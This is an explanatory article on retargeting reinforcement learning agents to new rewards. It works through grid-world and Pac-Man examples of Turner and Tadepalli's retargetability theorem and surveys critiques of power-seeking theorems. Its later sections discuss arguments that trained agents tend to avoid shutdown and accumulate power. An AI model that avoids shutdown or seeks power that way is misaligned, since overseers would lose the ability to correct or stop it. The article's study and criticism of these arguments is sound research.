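# Task-agnostic reinforcement learning and retargetability: redirecting an agent to a new goal without retraining from scratch

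## Reward, policy, exploration and three ways to change an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to states or actions to specify what the agent should achieve. An algorithm is task-agnostic if it is not built around one particular reward, so the same code can train an agent to walk or to stack boxes. Loosely speaking, it is retargetable if changing the reward changes what the agent ends up doing.

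Neither property determines how much work it takes to change the goal. An algorithm may be able to train an agent for a new goal even if the agents it has already trained are useless for that goal. Most research has trained one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for one fixed reward. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence on a single reward as an obstacle to moving agents to new objectives. Redirecting an agent or an algorithm means making it pursue a different reward, by any method.

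### A row of squares with a key and a sword

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a rule for where the agent starts, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

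A small grid world can illustrate all of this. It is a row of six squares, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with a key on square 1 and a sword on square 6. The agent starts on square 3 and can step left or right, and each step always succeeds. An episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches either object. Stepping onto the key gives a reward of 1, and every other step, including the one onto the sword, gives 0.

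The key and the sword come from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which considers what happens in the Atari adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* when the two objects swap rewards. That game is much bigger than the row of squares, and its player can carry things. In the row of squares, picking up an object ends the episode, so the state only needs to contain the number of the agent's square. If the agent could pick up the key and keep walking, the state would also have to record what it was carrying.

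A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. "Always step left" is a policy for the six squares, and so is "toss a coin". To compare them one needs the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onwards with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 count as 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. With a factor of 0, the agent would consider only the next reward. In the row of squares with a factor of 0.9, "always step left" from square 3 earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0.9.

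The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ after that. The most useful version is $Q^*$, which assumes the best possible choices from then on. When every step has a certain outcome, as here, it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $s'$ the square on which the agent lands. Stepping left from square 2 is worth 1, because it reaches the key at once. Stepping left from square 3 is worth 0.9 times the best that square 2 has to offer, so 0.9. Stepping right from square 3 costs two extra steps, one out and one back, and comes to 0.73. Once these numbers are known, the best policy is simply to take the action with the larger one.

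### Learning, exploring and keeping records

An agent that knew the transitions and the reward could calculate its values directly. Usually it knows neither at the start and has to estimate the values from experience. After action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and next state $s'$, Q-learning moves the old estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. A lookup table with one entry for each pair of state and action can hold the estimates for six squares, but this does not work for camera images. For those, deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, as Echchahed and Castro (2025) explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network stores what it learns in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Some methods train a network for the policy directly, without a value function,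 and others use both a policy and a value function.

The agent also has to decide how to act while its estimates are still poor. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* describes two options. The agent can exploit what it has found by taking an action with the highest current estimate of $Q$, or explore by sometimes taking a different action to improve the estimates. The epsilon-greedy rule is a simple compromise. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the agent picks at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes one with the highest estimate.

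How much an $\epsilon$-greedy agent explores depends heavily on what it has already learned. An agent that steps at random from square 3 reaches the sword before the key in two episodes out of five. If the agent has learned that the key gives a reward, so that left looks best everywhere, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, then each step goes right with probability 0.05 and the agent reaches the sword first in only about 1 in 6,900 episodes. It loses nothing under the present reward, since reaching the sword earns no reward, but almost all the experience it collects from then on is about the left end of the row.

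Many algorithms store that experience in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly during training. Each entry records one transition, which consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, the buffer supplies data to the policy and, in some designs, to a world model, which is a learned approximation of the transition function.

A buffer can be used in online or offline learning. In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the environment and collects new transitions as its policy changes. In offline learning, the data are fixed, so an algorithm that lacks data on some action cannot try it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the aim as learning near-optimal policies from previously collected data.

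### When the reward moves from the key to the sword

Suppose the designers now change the reward function so that stepping onto the sword gives a reward of 1 and stepping onto the key gives 0. The table shows $Q^*$ before and after the change, rounded to two decimal places.

| Square | Left, key pays | Right, key pays | Left, sword pays | Right, sword pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.73 |
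| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

All eight values have changed, and in every row the larger one is now on the right instead of the left. "Always step left", which was the best policy, now earns nothing from any square.

The transitions have not changed. Moving left from square 4 still leads to square 3, and every entry in the replay buffer still correctly records where the agent was, what it did and where it landed. Only the rewards are out of date, and only for two kinds of entry. The step from square 2 onto the key should now have a reward of 0, and the step from square 5 onto the sword should have a reward of 1.

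The old policy does not refer to the key. It lists which step to take from each square, so the agent will keep walking left unless someone trains it further or recomputes the policy. Turner and Tadepalli note that they are speaking loosely when they use a reward function to represent a trained network's goals. Reward adjusts the network during training, but this does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on. Changing an agent's goal therefore requires altering the reward function and then using some procedure to change the agent's behaviour to match.

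All of this assumes that only the reward has changed. Di Ventura and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a family of MDPs, which share the same states, actions, transitions, starting rule and discount factor and differ only in their rewards. Murphy separates problems with many goals from multi-task learning, where the dynamics may also differ. If someone added a trapdoor to square 4, the stored transitions would be wrong too, which is a harder problem.

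### Three ways to redirect

The most obvious way is to discard the weights and the data, put in the new reward and rerun the algorithm from scratch. In the row of squares, all estimates go back to zero and the agent wanders from square 3 until it reaches the sword by chance. This takes a full training run's worth of new experience and computation, and possibly more than the first run if the new reward is harder to find. It requires only an environment that gives the new reward when the agent earns it.

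Alternatively, the engineers can continue training from what the agent already has. They can keep the weights and let the agent go on acting under the new reward, so that its estimates move step by step from the left half of the table towards the right half. The amount of new experience this takes is hard to predict. It may be a small fraction of what the first run needed, or it may be no smaller at all. The engineers can also keep the replay buffer, recompute the rewards in it and train offline on the result. This takes no new experience, but perhaps as much computation as the first run. It also requires a new reward that someone can evaluate on old records, such as the formula "1 for reaching square 6". If the reward comes from a person who presses a button whenever the robot does well, that person would have to sit through the recordings.

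An agent can also compute a new policy from what it has stored, with no further training. If it has kept a table of transitions, it can work backwards from the sword to find that stepping right is worth 1 from square 5, 0.9 from square 4, 0.81 from square 3 and 0.73 from square 2. The new policy is "always step right", and the agent has computed it without taking a step. This is planning with a stored model. Other methods prepare something different in advance, such as a network that takes a description of the reward as an extra input, and get the new policy directly from that.

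The term "zero-shot", common in this literature, is narrower than "without retraining". Di Ventura and colleagues call a method zero-shot only if it uses no fine-tuning, planning or substantial computation once the new reward arrives. The backwards calculation above would not qualify, even though it involves no training.

When the goal changes, computing from storage needs no new experience beyond what it takes to specify the reward. The computation ranges from a single pass through a network to a long search. But much of the work happens earlier, because someone has to gather the data and train the model or network before anyone knows the reward. Whether this saves work overall depends on how many different rewards the agent is later given.

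Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick machine parts out of a bin and set them on a tray, with a reward of 1 for each part in place. The factory now wants the same parts in a box to the left of the tray. The motors, the weight of the parts and the friction of the gripper have not changed, so everything the arm recorded about the results of its movements still holds. If the first training took 100,000 attempts of ten seconds each, it required between eleven and twelve days of continuous running, with someone on hand to pick up dropped parts and replace worn grippers.

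Retraining from scratch takes about twelve more days, and a third job would take about twelve more again. If the factory has a good simulator, gathering experience takes far less time, and starting over may be the sensible choice. Continuing to train on the real arm takes an unknown fraction of the twelve days. Training on corrected records happens on computers while the arm sits idle. Computing the new behavior from a stored model or network might have the arm ready for the next shift, if somebody prepared a suitable one beforehand. These are only the times needed to try each method, and an attempt may fail. For example, the arm may never have moved to the left of the tray during its first job, in which case its records contain nothing about the box.

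## What task-agnostic and retargetable mean

Researchers use "task-agnostic" for both algorithms and phases of training. An algorithm is task-agnostic if engineers can apply it to many tasks without adjusting its settings for each one. Typical settings are network size, learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the amount of exploration. A phase of training is task-agnostic if the agent receives no reward during it for the task it will later have to do.

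The usual historical example of a task-agnostic algorithm is DQN, a form of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a neural network. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained it on 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, using the same network design and settings for every game. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a single configuration of their algorithm, DreamerV3, to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft.

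In both cases, the researchers reused the settings from one task to the next, but not the weights. They trained a new network from scratch for every game, so the results don't show whether a network that has learned one game could take up another goal. Atari games also differ in their rules and screens as well as in how they award points. Switching games is therefore a bigger change than changing the reward within a game, and success at 49 games is only indirect evidence about the smaller change.

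In the row of six squares with a key at one end and a sword at the other, a task-agnostic phase could have the agent wander for its first thousand steps with no reward, recording where each step led. Those records would later be equally useful for a reward on the key or on the sword, even if the algorithm that used them needed new settings for each reward. DQN is the opposite case, since its settings are general but it learns from the score of one particular game throughout.

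### Swapping utilities in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli define "retargetable" formally and introduce the definition with a simplified moment from Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. The game can end only in these three ways. The agent has a utility for each ending, a number that measures how desirable it is, and picks the ending with the highest utility.

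If the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, the agent walks straight into the ghost. The same three numbers can be assigned to the three objects in six ways, including this one.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

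The ghost wins in two rows, and a piece of fruit wins in four. Any three different numbers would give the same split. The numbers 10, 0 and 0 have only three distinct arrangements, and the ghost wins in one of them, so the ratio is still one to two.

Turner and Tadepalli call the full set of rearrangements of a parameter its orbit. The parameter, written $\theta$, is whatever the designers feed into the decision process, here a list of utilities and in reinforcement learning a reward function. Let $A$ be the set that contains only the ghost, let $B$ contain the cherry and the apple, and let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the process ends in set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The process is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ (a fixed rule for rearranging the numbers) such that, for every $\theta$,

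$$p(B \mid \theta) < p(A \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

In Pac-Man, "swap the ghost's number with the cherry's" is such a rule. If the ghost had the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards. The rule therefore turns each arrangement that favours the ghost into one that favours fruit, and it never turns two different arrangements into the same one. So in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour fruit as favour the ghost.

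This yields a ratio of at least one to one, whereas the table shows two to one. To get the larger ratio, Turner and Tadepalli define $n$-fold retargetability, which requires $n$ permutations. Each must turn every arrangement that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, the results must be parameters that the process accepts, and no two permutations may ever produce the same result. Pac-Man has two such permutations. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5). Swapping the ghost with the apple turns the same two arrangements into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are different and favour fruit.

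The theorem is then that in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\},$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of arrangements in the orbit that meet the condition. The proof uses the same counting as before. Each arrangement that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two arrangements share a partner.

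Under this definition, a process can be retargetable in one direction but not the other. This one is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit but not from the fruit to the ghost, because there are four fruit arrangements and only two ghost arrangements, so no permutation could turn all of the former into the latter. One can still send the agent into the ghost by giving the ghost a utility of 10, but the definition requires a single permutation that works in every case, and the existence of a suitable reward doesn't guarantee that.

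The row of squares shows the same thing with only two outcomes. The agent starts two steps from the key and three from the sword, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it values the key at 0.9 of its reward and the sword at 0.81. If the reward is 1 for the key and 0.95 for the sword, the best policy is to go for the key. Swapping the rewards makes the key worth 0.855 and the sword 0.81, so the best policy is still to go for the key. An optimal agent is therefore not retargetable from the key to the sword if the designers may use any pair of positive rewards, but it is retargetable in both directions if they use only 1 and 0.

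### Processes that pass without following the reward

Suppose a process picks one of the three endings at random, whatever their utilities. It ends with fruit with probability two-thirds under every arrangement, so it never favours the ghost and there is nothing to switch. Turner and Tadepalli count this process as retargetable, and in a later example they call such a case trivial. They call a process that always picks the ghost stubborn. It is not retargetable, because no rearrangement of the utilities changes its choice.

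A process that always picks the cherry technically meets the definition, though, because it never favours the ghost. Yet it ignores the utilities just as completely as the stubborn process does. The test therefore detects rigidity only when a process is stuck on the smaller set.

Turner and Tadepalli also give an example in which the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6 rather than a utility. The process goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and avoids it otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers makes the process avoid the ghost, so the process is five-fold retargetable, even though nobody would say it has a goal.

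Being retargetable in this sense is therefore much weaker than doing what the reward specifies. A term for the latter would need a stronger condition, for instance that the process picks each outcome under at least one permitted reward. The utility maximiser in Pac-Man meets this condition, but the random chooser and the chooser that always takes the cherry do not.

In reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli apply the definition of retargetability to the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. (Strictly, it produces a probability distribution over policies, because training is partly random.) Testing whether the process is retargetable means comparing complete training runs. In the row of squares, training with the reward on the key produces "always step left" and training with the reward on the sword produces "always step right", so the process is retargetable.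 However, an agent following the first policy still steps left if the designers move the reward after training.

A retargetable training process therefore helps engineers who are willing to rerun it from scratch, but it does not show that they can redirect an agent they have already trained. They could also apply the same definition to another procedure, such as starting from the robot arm's present weights, giving it a thousand more attempts under the new reward, and using whatever policy results. But this is a different process, and it might fail the test even if rerunning the training from scratch passes.

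### Whether task-agnostic algorithms are retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli write that "a good RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm is relatively task-agnostic," since an algorithm that could only train agents to clean rooms would not be much use. They say this suggests retargetability across the outcomes people might want.

"Suggests" seems about the right word for the connection. An algorithm that could find the best policy for every reward it was given would be as retargetable as an ideal maximiser, but no real algorithm can do this. The evidence for DQN and DreamerV3 comes from tasks people chose and rewards people wrote, and such rewards are a very unusual selection from any orbit. For example, a typical reward for making a simulated robot run rises smoothly with its speed, so a small improvement earns a small gain. Permuting those rewards among the robot's states would give neighbouring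 states unrelated rewards. Success on 150 ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how well an algorithm would learn from rewards like these.

Turner and Tadepalli point out that exploration also limits retargetability. If an algorithm's agents never find the way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, no change of reward will retarget it to outcomes outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable for this reason. A retargetable algorithm isn't necessarily task-agnostic either, because the random chooser passes the formal test for retargetability but cannot learn any task. It is reasonable to infer that a task-agnostic algorithm is retargetable if it is capable, can reach the outcomes in question and can learn from the rewards. Experiments are needed to check whether a given algorithm meets those conditions.

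### From more outcomes to more power

The theorem is connected to power only through the outcomes in the larger set. Pac-Man can reach the two fruit endings only if he escapes the ghost. Similarly, a switched-off agent has one possible future, while a running agent has many, and may have even more if it has plenty of resources. If the outcomes that require survival or resources outnumber those that do not, and if the training process is retargetable from the smaller set to the larger, then most permutations of the reward will lead to agents that survive and gather resources.

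Turner and Tadepalli describe a policy as seeking power when it heads for states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of rewards. The idea comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that Turner and other colleagues published in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of these theorems, restates their definition as

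$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions one considers possible. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

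Having more options raises power, as a simple example shows. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If a state leads to only one final state, where the agent then stays forever, its power is the average reward of that final state, which is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two such final states, it can take the better one, whose reward averages 2/3, so power is 2/3. With three final states, power is 3/4.

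The 2021 paper showed that most rewards make it optimal to keep options open in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal, which matters because trained networks seldom are. Their theorem covers agents whose choices can be switched by permutations. They do not yet see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

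They then argue that once training becomes good enough, most settings of the reward will produce agents that seek power in the real world. The theorem alone does not establish this. Part of the argument, which they label as speculation, is that highly trained agents may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. They also list cases where the results are not concerning. The agent's goals may match people's (nobody would object to a robot mapmaker that avoids being deactivated), or its decisions may not be retargetable at all.

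A final exception is retargetability over actions instead of outcomes. For example, a machine might have five buttons, four of which switch it off. If each button has its own reward and a process presses the button with the highest reward, four fifths of the reward permutations lead to shutdown. If the rewards are assigned to later outcomes instead, and the fifth button makes many outcomes possible, most permutations lead the process to press the fifth button. The theorem holds in both cases, but it predicts shutdown for most permutations in the first case and the fifth button for most in the second.

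### Whether permuted rewards resemble real ones

Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers, so it is unclear what a count of shuffled rewards tells us about how agents are likely to behave given the choices their designers will make. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the problem of designer neutrality, because the theorem describes what would happen if designers used no judgement. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Helping is the best act in only six of the 24 permutations of the acts' true moral values, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

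Thorstad returns to the point in the 2026 paper with an agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. He grants that most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with different values, for example through a slightly different design or training environment, and that would need a separate argument.

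Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a reading on which the counting makes more sense. He uses permutations to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. If we have no idea which outcomes the agent prefers, we should consider any assignment of utilities to outcomes exactly as likely as any rearrangement of it. The result describes a default tendency. It supports a warning only if we also assume that developers can hardly be confident, before deploying an agent, that they have trained the tendency out, and that a superhuman agent with this tendency would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, in particular because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

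The engineers of a robot arm know a great deal about which outcomes it was trained towards, so I would not call them ignorant in this way.

The assumption of ignorance is closer to the truth for a large network whose goals nobody can determine by inspection. Tarsney's reading therefore makes the count defensible, but its conclusion then depends entirely on how much the developers know and control.

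The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose being caught by each of Pac-Man's four ghosts counts as a separate ending with its own utility. There are then four ways to die and two pieces of fruit, and if all six utilities differ, death is best in two thirds of the permutations. In a more elaborate version, Thorstad's 2026 paper replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most permutations favour going there.

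Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them out of trouble. If agents would instead see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do. The first option is not very convincing as a safety measure, because nobody has shown that a trained agent would care about the difference between one sheep and the next. The second is harder to answer. A defender of the counting argument could say that people train agents on goals that concern the outside world, so more of the differences that matter lie outside the shutdown state than inside it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the content of the goals, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to work without one.

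### Rewards and the goals of trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a trained network's goals match its reward function only loosely. This barely weakens the theorem, because it relates the reward used in training to the resulting behaviour. Swapping two rewards may switch the behaviour whether or not the agent cares about reward.

It weakens the forecast about real-world agents more, because they will meet situations they did not train on, where their behaviour depends on whatever they learned. Thorstad's 2024 paper separates the function that training rewards from any function the network comes to optimise internally. He objects that the speculation about internal goals goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own detailed argument.

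Turner has since come to agree partly with the critics. He came to think that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, and that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function rather than policies that are optimal for a training reward. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he still worries that people will turn AI systems into agents and instruct them to carry out large projects, that states will misuse AI, and that power will collect in opaque decision-making systems and their owners. But he says there is no good evidence or argument that future language models will become an existential threat without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task.

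### Keeping options open and taking power

An agent that likes to keep its options open may still have no interest in power as people ordinarily understand it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines this with an imaginary superintelligent agent named Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He counts an act as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random, which is a low bar. He finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources.

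The bias towards later choices resembles Turner and Tadepalli's result, but Gallow points out that it can conflict with the bias against chance. More plans pass through an act that opens up choices, which makes Sia more likely to pick one of them, but those plans are also less predictable, which makes Sia less likely to pick them. Gallow says he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a particular decision.

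An agent also may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not trying to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things besides money. He argues that to support a forecast of catastrophe, one must show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A proof that agents avoid being shut down does little to show this. It helps explain why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous in the first place.

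Tarsney's own results fall in between. He models agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes in a decision tree, and concludes that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, and the result has no predictive value in those cases. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

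He also objects that the earlier theorems assume agents that maximise, or have been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. This criticism is fair to the 2021 paper but less fair to Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem, which applies even to the process that takes a number from 1 to 6. They do rely on rewards, though, when they apply the theorem to reinforcement learning.

### Goals that fit the training data

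Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address part of the worry about arbitrary rewards by permuting only what training leaves undetermined. They assume the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

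Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's experience fits either a goal of reaching the coin or a goal of reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a terminal state, which the agent visits once. Carrying on leads to other states, some of which it can return to again and again. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits that it can make to one of these recurring states, counting from the first step. If shutdown is the best choice under the learned goal, then

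$$r_{\text{shutdown}} \ge V \, r_{\text{recurring}}.$$

When $V$ is greater than 1, the shutdown state must have the larger reward. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the larger one $V$ times by carrying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so it carries on.

The discount factor determines how many states this works for. If the agent first reaches a state on step 30 and can then stay there for ever, $V$ is about 75 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only about 0.47 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which is below 1, so the argument fails. If $V$ exceeds 1 for $n$ states, the process is $n$-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Leaving ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

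Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. They present these assumptions as simplifications and would like others to relax them.

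The random draw is probably the weakest of these assumptions. It treats the reward an agent assigns to an unfamiliar state as unrelated to anything the agent learned, whereas the CoinRun agent pursued its wrong goal consistently, as though new levels resembled old ones. Thorstad (2026) expects such errors to shrink as systems train on a broader range of situations. He cites a simple agent that was trained to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, it rejected the idea. A chat model's answer is weak evidence of how a trained agent would behave, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

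The proof also doesn't show how to redirect an agent. Krakovna and Kramar swap rewards within a goal the agent has already learned, and only among states it never visited in training. If the designers made the same swap in their own reward function and retrained the agent on the same experience, it would receive the same rewards and learn the same policy.

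## Why a reward the agent never finds cannot redirect it

Krakovna and Kramar's swap would leave training unchanged because it moves rewards only among states the agent never visited. Training would also be the same under any two reward functions that differ only in such states. Suppose an agent in the row of six squares never gets past square 4 during training. Whether the sword on square 6 gives a reward of 0, 1 or 1,000, the agent sees the same squares, receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and ends up with the same policy.

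Training is partly random, so a precise version needs probabilities. Imagine two training runs, one with reward function $R$ and one with $R'$, that use the same random numbers throughout. They are identical until the agent first visits a state where $R$ and $R'$ differ. If $\delta$ is the probability that such a visit happens at any point in training, then for every set $X$ of policies

$$\left|P(\pi \in X \mid R) - P(\pi \in X \mid R')\right| \le \delta.$$

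If $\delta$ is 0, changing the reward has no effect. If $\delta$ is 0.01, changing the reward can change the probability of any behaviour by at most one percentage point. This holds however the algorithm learns. Even a neural network, which extrapolates to states it has never seen, extrapolates in the same way in both runs.

$\delta$ depends on how the agent behaves, so it can be much smaller for a trained agent than for a new one. Suppose the designers leave the key's reward at 1 and raise the sword's from 0 to 10, which makes the sword the better goal. A new agent that steps at random soon finds the sword. An agent that has already learned to go left and explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$ has only about a 1 in 6,900 chance of finding it in each episode. Over another 100 episodes of training, $\delta$ is therefore about 1.4 per cent, and the agent will almost certainly still be walking to the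 key at the end.

### When the agent is told the reward

The argument assumes that the agent learns about the reward only through experience. If the designers give an algorithm the formula "10 for reaching square 6", it can use the formula in its calculations before the agent has reached that square. Turner and Tadepalli contrast an ideal maximiser of this kind with reinforcement learning. The maximiser searches every possible sequence of actions and picks one that leads to the highest reward, so it responds to a change of reward anywhere the agent can reach. But with five actions and 1,000 steps there are about $10^{699}$ sequences, so nobody can run it on a real game.

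An agent also needs to have learned how to reach the reward. An agent that has never passed square 4 has no record that square 5 leads to square 6, and the formula doesn't supply one. The agent can still search for the reward deliberately, because it has been given a description of what to look for.

An agent can fail to find a reward even with a perfect simulator. UCT is a planning method that simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note in *Go-Explore* that it scores 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* even when it can plan inside the game's own emulator. The emulator gives UCT exact transitions, but UCT still has to reach a reward in simulation to find it, and the game has too many states for that.

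### How long chance takes

An agent might face 20 choices in a row between two actions, only one of which is correct each time. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. After 100,000 episodes, the agent has about a 9 per cent chance of having found the reward. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3.1 million episodes, and adding ten more choices would multiply that number by 1,024. Making the reward larger doesn't help, because its size can't affect what the agent learns until the agent finds it.

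An agent that has learned to do something else is far less likely to find the reward than one that acts at random. Suppose the wrong action earns a small reward at every point in the chain, and the agent has learned to prefer it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it makes each correct choice with probability 0.05, and all 20 with probability about $10^{-26}$.

Turner and Tadepalli analyse a much easier case, a bandit problem with five arms. A bandit problem has no sequence of states. The agent just pulls an arm, sees its reward and chooses again. Each arm always pays the same amount, and the agent replaces its estimate for an arm with whatever the arm last paid. At worst, the agent tries the best arm only when it explores, and each of the four arms that it does not currently favour then has an equal chance. The probability that it has learned the best arm after $T$ trials is therefore at least

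$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^T.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.12 after 5 trials and 0.92 after 100. If the bound exceeds one half, the training process is retargetable from one arm to the other four, because the agent then probably follows the best arm wherever a swap puts it. This takes 28 trials with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 277 with $\epsilon = 0.01$. With the smaller $\epsilon$, the bound is only 0.22 after 100 trials. Turner and Tadepalli use 100 trials and treat the probability as close to 1, which is reasonable only if the agent explores enough.

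The bandit is easy because every reward is one action away. In the chain, the chance of finding the reward halves with each extra choice.

### The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*

The player starts *Montezuma's Revenge* in a room with a key, and needs the key to open a door and leave. The first level has 24 rooms, and the player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli imagine replacing the game's score with a reward at the end of the episode that depends only on what the agent is holding. Four numbers, one for each kind of item, define the reward, and retargeting the agent means permuting them.

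Turner and Tadepalli argue that no choice of the four numbers could get DQN out of the first room. Nair and colleagues (2015) reported that plain DQN scored zero on the game, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the key. If so, it never held any item, and each of these reward functions would have given it zero reward at every step, just as the original score did. It would have learned the same policy each time and stayed in the room. In their terms, DQN is like the stubborn process that always picks the ghost.

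This is an inference from a published score, since Turner and Tadepalli did not train DQN with different item rewards. A score of zero also doesn't quite establish that DQN never found the key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that even a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million. It adds that the poor results of early algorithms are "not necessarily a failure of exploration", since later ones reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method. DQN may therefore have touched the key a few times and failed to learn from it. If so, the rewards did differ in its experience and the strict argument does not apply, although the practical result was the same.

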